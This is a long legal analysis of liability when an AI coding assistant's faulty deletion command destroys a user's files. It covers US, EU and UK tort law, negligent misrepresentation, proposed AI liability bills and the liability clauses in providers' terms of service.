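OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that the user's act was an intervening cause is far stronger in this case than in the designer's, because the attack was a deliberate crime. The cases also differ because the designer had told the assistant exactly what the command was for.

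Joshi's position is closer to the designer's customer's, since neither used the assistant. If a court held that OpenAI owed a duty to people its users might harm, the customer could cite the decision. If OpenAI won because of the attacker's criminal intent, the ruling would matter less to the customer, because the designer meant no harm.

### Free speech and Section 230

Providers may also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars these claims. In the Character.AI case, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Joshi has told the court that free speech does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting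 Suit*.

Free speech is a weak defence to a claim over a faulty command. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but they allow more regulation of what code does when it runs. The designer objects to the deletion, not to any message the command conveyed. The provider would have a better free speech argument against a claim based on the assistant's assurance that the command was safe, because that assurance was a statement to a reader.

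Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. Social media companies have often relied on it. An assistant that composes a command itself is not passing on somebody else's content, though the defence might work if the assistant quoted a forum post word for word. The defence might also protect OpenAI from claims over the malicious conversation that an attacker created and shared on its site, although ChatGPT wrote part of that text. Joshi's complaint argues against a Section 230 defence before OpenAI has raised one.

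### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss through negligence or strict liability, so the claimant usually needs a physical injury or damage to property other than the defective product. Judges leave other losses mainly to contract law, because buyers and sellers can agree in advance who will bear them. In a 1965 case about a truck that bounced violently, the Supreme Court of California let the buyer recover the price and lost profits because the manufacturer had broken its warranty, but said that strict liability would not have covered them.

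Someone with a physical injury can usually recover lost earnings and medical bills as well, so the rule would not block the pastor's recovery if he proved his case. To avoid the rule, the designer would have to show that deleting files is damage to property.

A product liability claim does not require bodily injury. The company in the Johnson Hill case sued for the loss of its jet. The Restatement comment that Sneed quotes also covers products that damage only land or movable possessions, such as a herbicide that kills the wrong plants. But `rm` leaves the disk working, and a provider would say that the designer lost information and nothing physical. The designer could reply that the files existed as a physical pattern on the disk, and that the command made them as unusable as a fire would have.

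American courts have disagreed in insurance cases about whether the loss of data or software counts as damage to physical property. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that the loss of a computer's programming was physical damage under an insurance policy. Three years later a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property under a different policy. A provider and a designer could each find support in these cases, but neither case concerned product liability, and both depended on the wording of the policies.

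If a California court accepted that the files were property and the assistant was defective, the designer could claim the full 8,000, because California law does not exclude professional data as the EU directive does. If the court assigned 60% of the fault to the designer, the award would be 3,200, compared with 800 under the directive. If the court decided that the files were not property, the designer would recover nothing under strict liability, even for the family photos, and would depend largely on the contract the provider wrote.

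The customer would recover nothing from the provider under strict liability in either case, because the loss was only financial. A negligence claim would probably fail too. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California held that local businesses could not recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. California sometimes makes an exception when the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant, but the provider did not know that the customer existed. The figures in the negligence section are therefore optimistic for the customer, because they are based on compensation for the whole loss.

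### The AI LEAD Act and state bills

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A separate Senate bill would protect some developers whose users are professionals.

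The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. The designer who ran the command would then not have to argue that the AI is more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product, than the text of a mushroom guide, which they have not. The designer would still have to prove that the AI was defective, and a court could still find the designer at fault for deleting a folder without looking inside it.

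In 2025, some Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The moratorium's effect on ordinary lawsuits over defective products would have depended on its final wording.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not classify AI as a product. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI. It would help a third party such as the customer more than most proposals would, if a court counted lost income as an injury.

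## Comparing the assistant with a professional adviser

American and English courts are more willing to compensate purely financial loss when it results from careless advice. This helps the designer, who would then not have to show that deleted files are property. Surveyors, accountants and lawyers mostly give advice, and the client buys the house or signs the deed. If the client's act always ended the adviser's liability, hardly anyone could sue over bad advice. So the designer can admit running the command and still argue that the provider is liable as an adviser.

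### Assuming responsibility for advice

The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1963. An advertising agency wanted to know whether one of its clients could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on the reference and lost about £17,000, according to the Sydney Law Review's case note, *Liability in Negligence for Statement*. The agency's claim failed because of the disclaimer, but the judges held that without it the bank would have owed the agency a duty of care, even though the two had no contract.

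English lawyers call the basis of this duty an assumption of responsibility. According to a passage from the judgment in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*, advisers accept the responsibility through a general relationship, such as that of banker and customer, or for a single transaction. The law does not impose it on certain types of people. Lord Reid thought that a person asked for advice has three choices, which Skrine's *Mind Your Words* sets out: stay silent, give a qualified answer, or simply answer. Someone who simply answers, as the assistant did with the designer, accepts some responsibility for taking care.

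The case that best supports the provider is the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018). A company was selling one unit of a business park and had agreed to repay £495,000 of its loan. The evening before the sale, its solicitor emailed the lender that the company was repaying the whole loan, and attached documents giving up the lender's security over the remaining units. The lender signed them without checking its own file and lost almost £370,000. The Court found the solicitor grossly careless but held that she owed the lender no duty, because the lender knew the terms of the deal and could not reasonably rely on her description of them. Lord Wilson found no case in which anyone had assumed responsibility for a careless statement about a fact "wholly within the knowledge" of the person who relied on it.

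The contents of the disk were wholly within the designer's knowledge, so if the assistant had wrongly said that `/data/client` was empty, the claim would probably fail under *Steel*. But the assistant's mistake was about how a shell reads a space, which the designer did not know and was relying on the assistant to get right. It is harder to say whether the designer could reasonably rely on the assistant without first running `ls`, which is nearly as easy as opening a file.

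The UK Supreme Court also cited an earlier judge's view that advisers are usually liable only if they know the other person will act on the advice without independent inquiry. Providers can hardly deny knowing this, since Anthropic has published figures showing how readily people approve commands.

English law has not settled whether a provider assumes responsibility for what its chatbot tells people. In *Chatbots duty of care*, Wong expects the answer to depend heavily on how the company describes its product. A court might hold a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" to the standard of a human secretary. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer could remove the duty entirely, but he also doubts that a company should be responsible for everything a user can manipulate a chatbot into writing.

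A Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, though it cited no authority for the duty of care. The airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own discount, while the designer's assistant was writing about a disk its provider didn't own.

In August 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement that courts may consult but need not follow. According to *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the statement envisages liability where a chatbot speaks for an organisation or where someone represents the chatbot's output as accurate. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* adds that developers of narrow applications are more exposed than developers of general-purpose models. By that reasoning,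 the designer would have a better claim against a company selling a tool just for writing shell commands than against the developer of a general-purpose model.

### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

Many American courts, including Tennessee's, follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a defendant liable for carelessly supplying false information on which someone justifiably relies. The defendant must have supplied the information in the course of business or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest. A company that charges for its assistant clearly meets this condition, and one that offers it for free probably does too, since companies use free versions to attract paying customers.

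The information must be false. The provider could argue that a command is an instruction and so is neither true nor false, but the assistant also falsely told the designer that the command cleared temporary files. Instructions can also imply that following them will work. In *Bilt-Rite v. The Architectural Studio*, an architect's plans stated that a contractor could build a school's metal and glass walls by normal methods. The contractor, like the designer, followed someone else's written instructions. It found that the walls needed special methods, which cost far more, and sued for negligent misrepresentation, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The contractor and the architect had no contract with each other. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted section 552 in 2005 and let the claim proceed, according to PastPaperHero's *Bilt-Rite Contractors, Inc. v. The Architectural Studio*.

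The next element is harder for the designer to prove. The defendant must have supplied the information to guide others "in their business transactions". The contractor was bidding for a building job, whereas the designer was tidying a disk. A court might accept that clearing out old projects is part of running a freelance business, but the family photos have nothing to do with business. A home user who lost only photos would find this element even harder to prove.

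The defendant must also have failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information. Inadequate testing would count here, as it does in an ordinary negligence claim, and so would the explanation's confident wording.

The last elements are justifiable reliance and the financial loss it causes. In South Carolina, according to the handbook chapter *Negligent Misrepresentation*, claimants cannot recover if they could have discovered the truth through due diligence. The provider would argue that the designer could have looked in the folder. The designer would reply that doing so would not have taught them how to use quotation marks. If the designer's reliance was justifiable but somewhat careless, many courts would reduce the award under comparative fault.

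The customer cannot bring this claim against the provider, because the customer never saw the assistant's answer and section 552 protects only the people the defendant means to guide.

### A book, a consultant and a colleague

A court that has never dealt with an AI assistant will probably compare it with the kinds of adviser it already knows. The table compares four sources of the same command on features that matter in court cases about advice.

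| Feature | Reference book | Hired IT consultant | Helpful colleague | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailoring | None | To the client and the machine | To what the colleague knows of the job | To the request, without seeing the disk |
| Knowledge of reliance | Readers in general | This client | This person | Users in general, though each one asks directly |
| Payment | Price of the book | Fee | None | Subscription or nothing |
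| Claimed expertise | Usually high | High | Usually modest | High in advertising, lower in the warnings |
| Chance to question | None | Throughout the job | Whenever both are free | At once, but the answer may repeat the error |

The provider would prefer to compare the assistant with a book, but that comparison fails mainly because the assistant tailored its command to the designer's situation. A manual or forum answer would have left the designer to fill in the folder's name. A technical book has also usually had an editor, and often a reviewer who tried the examples, whereas nobody checked the designer's command before it appeared on the screen.

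A hired consultant is a closer match for the assistant, since both tailor their advice and appear skilled. But a consultant would look at the disk before deleting anything, or at least ask what was on it. The consultant and client can each ask the other questions, and the consultant usually knows better which ones matter. A consultant can also charge more for a riskier job, while a subscriber to the assistant pays the same for a recipe as for a command that deletes a folder.

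Unlike a doctor or lawyer, the assistant has no licence, no regulator that could discipline it and no professional duty of loyalty to a client. But an IT consultant does not normally need a licence either, and most American courts have refused to recognise "computer malpractice" as a separate claim. The consultant still has to take reasonable care. So the lack of a licence is a reason not to hold the assistant's provider to professional standards, but it doesn't excuse the provider from taking reasonable care.

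In the United States, an adviser may even benefit legally from being outside the professions. Chun's article *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*, from about 2023, cites the law professor Claudia Haupt on the broad free speech protection for people who give wrong medical advice outside professional relationships. That protection makes more sense for a neighbour than for a company that sells answers.

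A provider might also like to compare the assistant to a helpful colleague, especially if the designer used a free version, because courts seldom find that someone assumed legal responsibility in a casual remark. But the provider runs a business, and free advice is not always casual. Estates Gazette reports Lord Denning's view, in a case about a forecast by the oil company Esso, that a professional can voluntarily assume responsibility for unpaid advice. The assistant also differs from a colleague, who might have remembered that the designer kept current work in `/data/client`.

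The assistant's closest human equivalent is perhaps a consultant who works by email from the client's description and never sees the machine. A court would expect that consultant to get the quotation marks in the command right and to tell the client to look in the folder before running it, but not to know what the folder contained.

### Yao's account of following AI instructions

Yao turns the comparison with advisers into a general rule for cases of a "human following AI instructions", in which the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit, they respond to each other, and each knows what the other is doing. Yao does not think current AI systems can do this, but they imitate it well enough for users to treat them as competent partners. This can lead to harm when the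 user does not know how reliable an answer is or where it came from.

Yao bases the user's obligations on cases about professionals who consult specialists, such as a physician relying on a radiologist. These professionals must use independent judgment, notice obvious mistakes, and ask about anything ambiguous or outside the specialist's competence. Yao would also require the provider to give the user the means to question the AI's advice, including confidence scores, signs of uncertainty, sources, and warnings when a question falls in an area where the model had little training data. Fault would then depend on whether the provider showed this information and whether the user ignored it.

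The provider does badly by this standard. The assistant gave no sources, and its explanation had apparently already covered what the command would delete, which the designer should have asked about.

However, the information Yao wants providers to display might not have prevented the loss. If the model was confident but wrong, its confidence score would only have reassured the designer. A link to the manual for `rm` would have confirmed that `-rf` deletes folders without asking, which was what the designer wanted. A preview listing `/data/client` and `archive/tmp` as two separate targets would have been far more useful. Yao recommends previews for AI agents about to take a risky action themselves, but a preview is at least as justified when the person about to act can't read the command.

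It is also doubtful that an ordinary user should have the same duty to question advice as a physician, who has medical training. Patients can question their doctor too, but courts do not usually blame them for missing a mistake in a prescription. The designer was closer to the patient in understanding the syntax, but knew what was on the disk and in that respect was more like the physician.

A provider could argue that its assistant is a "pure tool", a category Yao leaves to ordinary product liability and warning rules. Pure tools, such as calculators and search engines, take a specific input and return a limited output for the user to accept or reject. An exchange of one question and one command could fit that description. Yao says courts should classify the particular step that caused harm, but this helps only if they can agree whether that step was writing the command or running it.

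Another problem is that a provider could simply print "unverified, test before use" under every command and shift much of the blame to users without improving its model. Yao accepts that such displays may overload people instead of helping them judge, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions or how people actually rely on AI. In the designer's case, the framework is useful mainly because it makes the wording of the explanation relevant, alongside the command.

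### Lawyers, doctors and their tools

Professional users have duties that they cannot hand over to an assistant. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their responsibility to ensure their filings were accurate, and fined them $5,000.

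The decision concerned the lawyers' duties to the court, and OpenAI was not a party, so the ruling does not show that a provider owes nothing when a professional relies on its output. Yao would still consider whether the interface presented the invented cases as real. The English position on lawyers is similar. According to DAC Beachcroft, under the Taskforce's statement a barrister who leaves invented authorities in a submission breaches their duty of care and may also be in contempt of court.

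A lawyer can check a citation in a legal database within minutes. The designer also had a simple check available but had no professional training in when to use it and owed no duty to a court.

American law on medicines gives AI providers a more useful precedent. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor usually does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Yao notes that the Supreme Court of Texas applied the rule in 2012 even though the manufacturer had also marketed to patients.

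The equivalent argument is that a provider that properly warns a trained user has done enough for the people that user serves. But the rule covers only failures to warn, and a manufacturer still has to answer for a contaminated medicine. The missing quotation marks are more like contamination. Also, no trained person stood between the provider and the designer, and the designer, who stood between the provider and the customer, understood the command no better than the customer would have.

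### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes certain programs that advise clinicians. FDA explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, whose current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced guidance from earlier that month. One condition for exclusion is that the software is intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists this condition and the others.

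To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, as Frier Levitt explains. Software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency will tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Hooper Lundy.

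The FDA also believes that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when the decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for still not explaining which decisions are "time-critical".

The test determines whether the FDA regulates a program, not who is liable when a patient is harmed, but it can sensibly be applied to commands. In one way a command is easier to review than a diagnosis, because the whole line is on the screen and anyone who knows the shell's rules can work out what it targets. An experienced administrator could do this for the designer's command in seconds, but might not manage it at three in the morning with a company's website down. Even an expert could not tell from an installation command alone that an attacker had registered the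 package name.

The FDA's condition assumes a trained reader. Software for patients and caregivers can still fall under the agency's device rules, and Covington notes that the new guidance does not address consumer-facing decision support. Seeing the basis of a recommendation is of little use to a home user who lacks the knowledge to assess it.

### The RISE Act

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) on 12 June 2025. The bill would go much further than the learned intermediary rule by making AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client.

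To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, redacting only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and give professionals clear documentation of known ways the product fails. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm caused by the failure to update. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

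The bill was due to take effect on 1 December 2025 but has not become law. A June 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still lists it in the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Lummis argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers should verify what AI systems produce and take responsibility for their own advice. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she says her RISE Act would create "predictable standards" without giving AI blanket immunity. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* presents the bill as a trade in which developers disclose more and professionals exercise judgment. The argument has some merit, because a professional knows the client, can refuse the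 recommendation and often carries insurance, while a developer cannot supervise every use of a general model. Better documentation would also help people outside the professions.

The main objection is that the client may bear part of the loss. Suppose a licensed accountant pastes the faulty command while preparing a tax return and destroys records worth 4,000 to the client. If a court would compensate that loss, assign 60 percent of the fault to the accountant and 40 percent to the provider, and hold each liable only for its own share, the client would normally recover 2,400 from the accountant and 1,600 from the provider. If the bill's immunity applied, the client could not recover the 1,600, and if the accountant had also taken reasonable care, the client would recover nothing, however careless the provider had been.

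Documentation is also a poor substitute for fixing the fault. A sentence in a model card about unquoted spaces would help very few accountants, and a provider that no longer had to pay for such errors would have less reason to prevent them. Professionals may also not be entirely free to avoid AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's warning that English professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. If that becomes the standard, it will be harder to justify making professionals bear the whole risk of tools they have to use.

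### System administrators and home users

A system administrator looks after an organisation's computers and may run deletion commands every day, but would probably not be a learned professional under the RISE Act. The Act's definition requires a licence, certification or other authorisation from a federal or state authority, as well as professional standards and a duty of care to clients. Administrators often hold certificates from companies such as Microsoft or Red Hat, but those are not public authorities. An administrator on an organisation's staff also has an employer instead of clients.

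The accountant meets the definition but may not understand the command at all. A licence shows that someone can judge advice within their own profession, and an accountant's licence doesn't cover shell syntax. The bill does require the professional to be exercising independent judgment while serving a client, so a court could refuse to apply the immunity to such a mistake, but the wording is open to dispute. The FDA's question about independent review would be a better way to distinguish between these users, because it concerns what the person can check.

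*Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026) reports that, under the Taskforce's statement, a non-commercial user is less likely than a commercial one to be at fault for relying on AI. This distinction protects the home user but groups the freelance designer with the administrator, although the designer's business is design. The statement's driving example suggests that what the user knew is a better test. Mishcon de Reya explains that a court would probably reduce the damages of someone who followed an AI's route knowing that it involved serious hazards they could have avoided. The same reasoning would apply to an administrator who noticed the missing quotation marks and ran the command anyway, but not to the designer.

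Negligence law can account for these differences without a special immunity, because it already expects more from people who practise a skilled trade. A court might put 80% of the fault on an administrator who ran the command, but 60% on the designer in the same position and less on a home user who had never opened a terminal. It should not automatically put all the fault on the administrator. Apple's programmers missed the same error in 2001, and the administrator may have turned to the assistant because it was supposed to be good at details like this.

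## What the terms of service say and whether they hold

Providers try to settle in advance how losses will be divided, through terms of service that users accept when they open an account. If those terms hold in full, they matter more than who was careless, because they limit what a subscriber can recover to a few months' fees.

### The main clauses

People who use ChatGPT in the United States, and in most countries outside Europe, agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Under these terms, they "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using it, with human review where appropriate. In the designer's case, only the designer was available to review the command. OpenAI provides the service "as is", meaning it makes no promise about quality, and users accept that they use the output at their "sole risk".

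Under the American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users similarly agree that they should not rely on an output without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic also warns that detail can make a wrong answer look right. This version was still current in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Consumer Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies.

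Cursor's users agree to evaluate every suggestion and to bear "all risks associated with" using it, under a clause that Farrag and Saber quote. Under another clause, anyone who turns on the mode that lets Cursor run code without asking accepts the risk of data loss and must arrange safeguards, testing and monitoring. GitHub makes individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating what its AI features produce. ConductAtlas reports that Google warns users of NotebookLM, a tool for working with documents, to "evaluate all output" before relying on it.

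OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and require them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 documents covering nine coding tools. Two researchers independently classified the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data use and automation. The terms usually gave users the rights to whatever the AI wrote and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Treude considers this coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent carries out a long series of changes.

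On that view, the terms suit the designer's case fairly well, because the designer could see the command before it ran. But Treude also found that products rarely show users these duties while they work. The designer would have seen the duty to evaluate output at most once, when opening the account, and it did not appear beside the command.

### What the cap is worth

A liability cap limits what a provider has to pay even when it is at fault. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula but counts only payments from the previous six months.

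Someone who pays $20 a month passes $100 in fees with the sixth payment. OpenAI's cap therefore starts at $100 and reaches $240 after a year, while Anthropic's never rises above $120. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either company. With the provider 40% at fault, the designer's own claim was worth $3,200 under pure comparative fault. OpenAI's cap would let the designer recover at most 7.5% of that, and Anthropic's less than 4%.

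Users may not recover even these sums. OpenAI separately excludes damages for lost data, and Anthropic excludes damages of every kind, including direct ones. Taken literally, Anthropic's exclusion leaves nothing for its cap to limit, so the cap is probably a fallback in case a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. Both companies' limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a user can't tell from the terms alone what a claim is worth.

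OpenAI's American terms also send most disputes to a private arbitrator, one claimant at a time, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to arbitrate over $240. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50, which spreads the cost. Users can also go to small claims court. In California, individuals can claim up to $12,500 there, so the designer could cheaply sue for the full $8,000, though OpenAI could still rely on its liability cap.

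### Whether the user did the checking

A provider could cite the duty to evaluate output as evidence that the designer was at fault. It would then have to show that the designer had not checked the command properly, and companies' own systems are of little help in showing this.

Farrag and Saber compared the terms with the products' documented behavior. They archived 121 items, including the manuals of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers, and looked at nine points in a software project, from assigning a task to releasing the result. They found no record at any of these points that the user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change.

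Cursor sells a feature that scores the risk of a proposed change and can approve the change if the score is below a limit the user has set. Cursor warns that this doesn't replace a full review, and the user remains responsible for evaluating Cursor's suggestions. Farrag and Saber point out that people can delegate a task and still answer for it, so the arrangement is consistent. But it is harder to blame a user for a poor evaluation when the provider sold the software that did the evaluating.

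The study relies on what companies publish, which may differ from what their systems store. Other readers also refuted five of the eight claims Farrag and Saber made that something was missing from the documentation. Their finding that the record of checking is missing was not one of the eight, but it is the same kind of claim and deserves some caution.

If the designer sued, the provider would normally have to prove the designer's share of the fault, so the lack of a record would mainly hurt the provider's case. The clause would still help the provider a little by showing that it had told the designer to check. A court might also infer from the deletion that the designer was careless, because listing the folder would have prevented it.

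Large companies sometimes have a lighter written duty to check AI output than individuals do. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 expressions about checking output and found nine in GitHub's terms for individual users, but none in its AI terms for large customers. Individual users therefore have an express duty to test GitHub's output, which those AI terms don't impose even on a corporation with its own security team. General law may still expect the corporation to check. Anthropic does not make this distinction, since its *Commercial Terms* also leave the customer to evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose.

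### Cover for copyright claims

Several providers give business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses or legal costs, but for a different risk. OpenAI protects companies that use its Enterprise product, or build on its models, against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Anthropic gives paying business customers similar protection. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google and Adobe among the companies that had made such promises by the end of 2023, and notes that users of free versions generally get no protection.

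These promises do not cover damage. If an employee wiped a client's server with a faulty command, OpenAI's copyright indemnity would help the employer only if the client claimed that the command infringed a copyright. The only clause in OpenAI's service terms specifically about generated code is a warning that open-source licences may apply to the code.

The copyright promises weaken the argument that a provider cannot take on unpredictable losses from millions of outputs, because providers accepted one such risk when business customers worried about it. Providers can answer that infringement depends largely on how they trained the model, whereas the damage a command does depends on the customer's machine. This answer is stronger when the command affects a folder the customer had forgotten than when the model left quotation marks out of the command.

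### Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

OpenAI offers private users in Europe a much better contract. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, it promises to provide the service with reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses that result from a breach of the terms or were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. For private use, there is no cap on liability and no indemnity, and users can sue in their local courts. The designer could argue that an assistant supplied with reasonable skill would have put quotation marks around a folder name containing a space.

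The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (September 2025) still caps the company's liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. The cap does not apply to death or injury caused by Anthropic's negligence, or to the consumer's legal right to a service that is fit for purpose. The designer could therefore argue that an assistant that writes unsafe deletion commands is unfit for purpose, and that the cap does not apply under Anthropic's own terms.

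European law explains most of this generosity. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for death or injury or inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. A court that finds a liability cap unfair normally removes it rather than raising it, so a provider that sets its cap too low may end up with none.

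Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, applied this law to six consumer services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Four annotators, working in pairs, used 59 questions to analyse 21 documents as they stood in November 2025. Paired annotators disagreed in 29 cases, which they resolved with help from an annotator experienced in legal terms. No provider promised accuracy. All six made users liable for outputs, and none gave them guidance on how to meet that responsibility. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the customer lived.

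Pandit and colleagues conclude that the terms are potentially unfair, partly because consumers must answer for the output of a model they cannot control. That is a reasonable reading of the directive, but only a court can decide whether a particular clause is unfair, and the researchers did not consider differences between national laws. They also say that every provider disclaims all assurance of quality, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of reasonable skill and care. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral updated their terms or policies after the analysis ended, which may explain the difference.

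A 2019 EU directive on digital services may help the designer more. It requires a service supplied to consumers to be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and it usually applies even if the consumer provides personal data instead of money. A provider can depart from that standard only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts a specific shortcoming, so a general notice that output may be wrong probably isn't enough. The directive leaves claims for damages to national law. The EU's product liability rules separately prevent the provider from limiting its liability for the family photos.

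In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar fairness test and prevents traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It also requires a trader to repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, such as the designer's photos, and reasonable care would have prevented this. The Act defines digital content as data produced and supplied in digital form, which seems to include a generated command. The provider could still argue that the user caused the damage by running the command. It may also limit its liability for such damage if the limit is fair.

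In an earlier British version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic accepted responsibility for losses that were a foreseeable result of its negligence. The designer's loss would probably meet that test, since programmers have known about the mistake for decades.

### When a freelancer is a consumer

These protections are for consumers, but the designer was clearing out old client projects. OpenAI's European contract adds business terms for anyone who uses the service commercially. These terms restore the 12-month cap and the exclusion of lost data, and require the user to sue in San Francisco under California law. A freelancer in Lisbon could therefore have to sue in California for at most $240.

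Anthropic's European consumer terms forbid any commercial use and exclude liability for lost business. But Anthropic says its commercial terms do not cover Claude Pro, its subscription for individuals. A freelancer who uses Pro for client work may therefore have broken the consumer terms without clearly being covered by the commercial terms.

The law may define a consumer differently from the provider. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone who makes a contract partly for work can still be a consumer if work is not the main purpose. A designer who mostly asks the assistant about recipes and holidays might qualify, while one who mostly uses it for client work would not. If a command the assistant recommended deleted both designers' photos, the first could have far stronger rights than the second.

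English law gives business users some protection too. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for negligently causing financial loss or property damage only if the exclusion is reasonable. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The judges considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could easily have obtained other advice, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear or insure the loss.

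The designer could not negotiate with the provider, adding quotation marks is easy, and a large company can insure itself more cheaply than a freelancer can. The provider's best argument is that the designer could have inspected the folder in seconds, whereas a second survey costs money. I expect the exclusion to be vulnerable, but OpenAI's choice of California law might prevent a court from applying the 1977 Act.

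### American limits on exclusions

American courts are more willing to enforce these terms if the user had clear notice of them and agreed. The user's main general defence is unconscionability. In California, the user must show both that the provider imposed the term unfairly and that the term itself is unfair, though a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

The designer had to accept the terms or do without the assistant, which is some evidence that the provider imposed them unfairly. Surprise is harder to show, because Anthropic prints its exclusions in capitals and tells users it does so to make sure they see them. A $120 cap on a $3,200 claim is harsh, but California courts have enforced low caps on cheap services before.

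In 1953 the Supreme Court of California upheld a clause that limited a burglar alarm company's liability to $50. Like an AI provider, the company charged a modest fee and did not know how much a customer might lose. The comparison is imperfect because an alarm company fails to stop someone else's theft, whereas the assistant wrote the command that deleted the files.

A provider's terms cannot protect it from every kind of claim. In 2007 the same court refused to enforce an agreement excusing gross negligence, in a case about a girl who drowned at a city's summer camp. Gross negligence means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. Leaving out one pair of quotation marks is probably ordinary carelessness. It might become gross negligence if the provider's tests had repeatedly shown the model deleting the wrong folders and the provider had released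 it unchanged. In 2025 the court ruled that a contract cannot limit damages for deliberate wrongdoing either.

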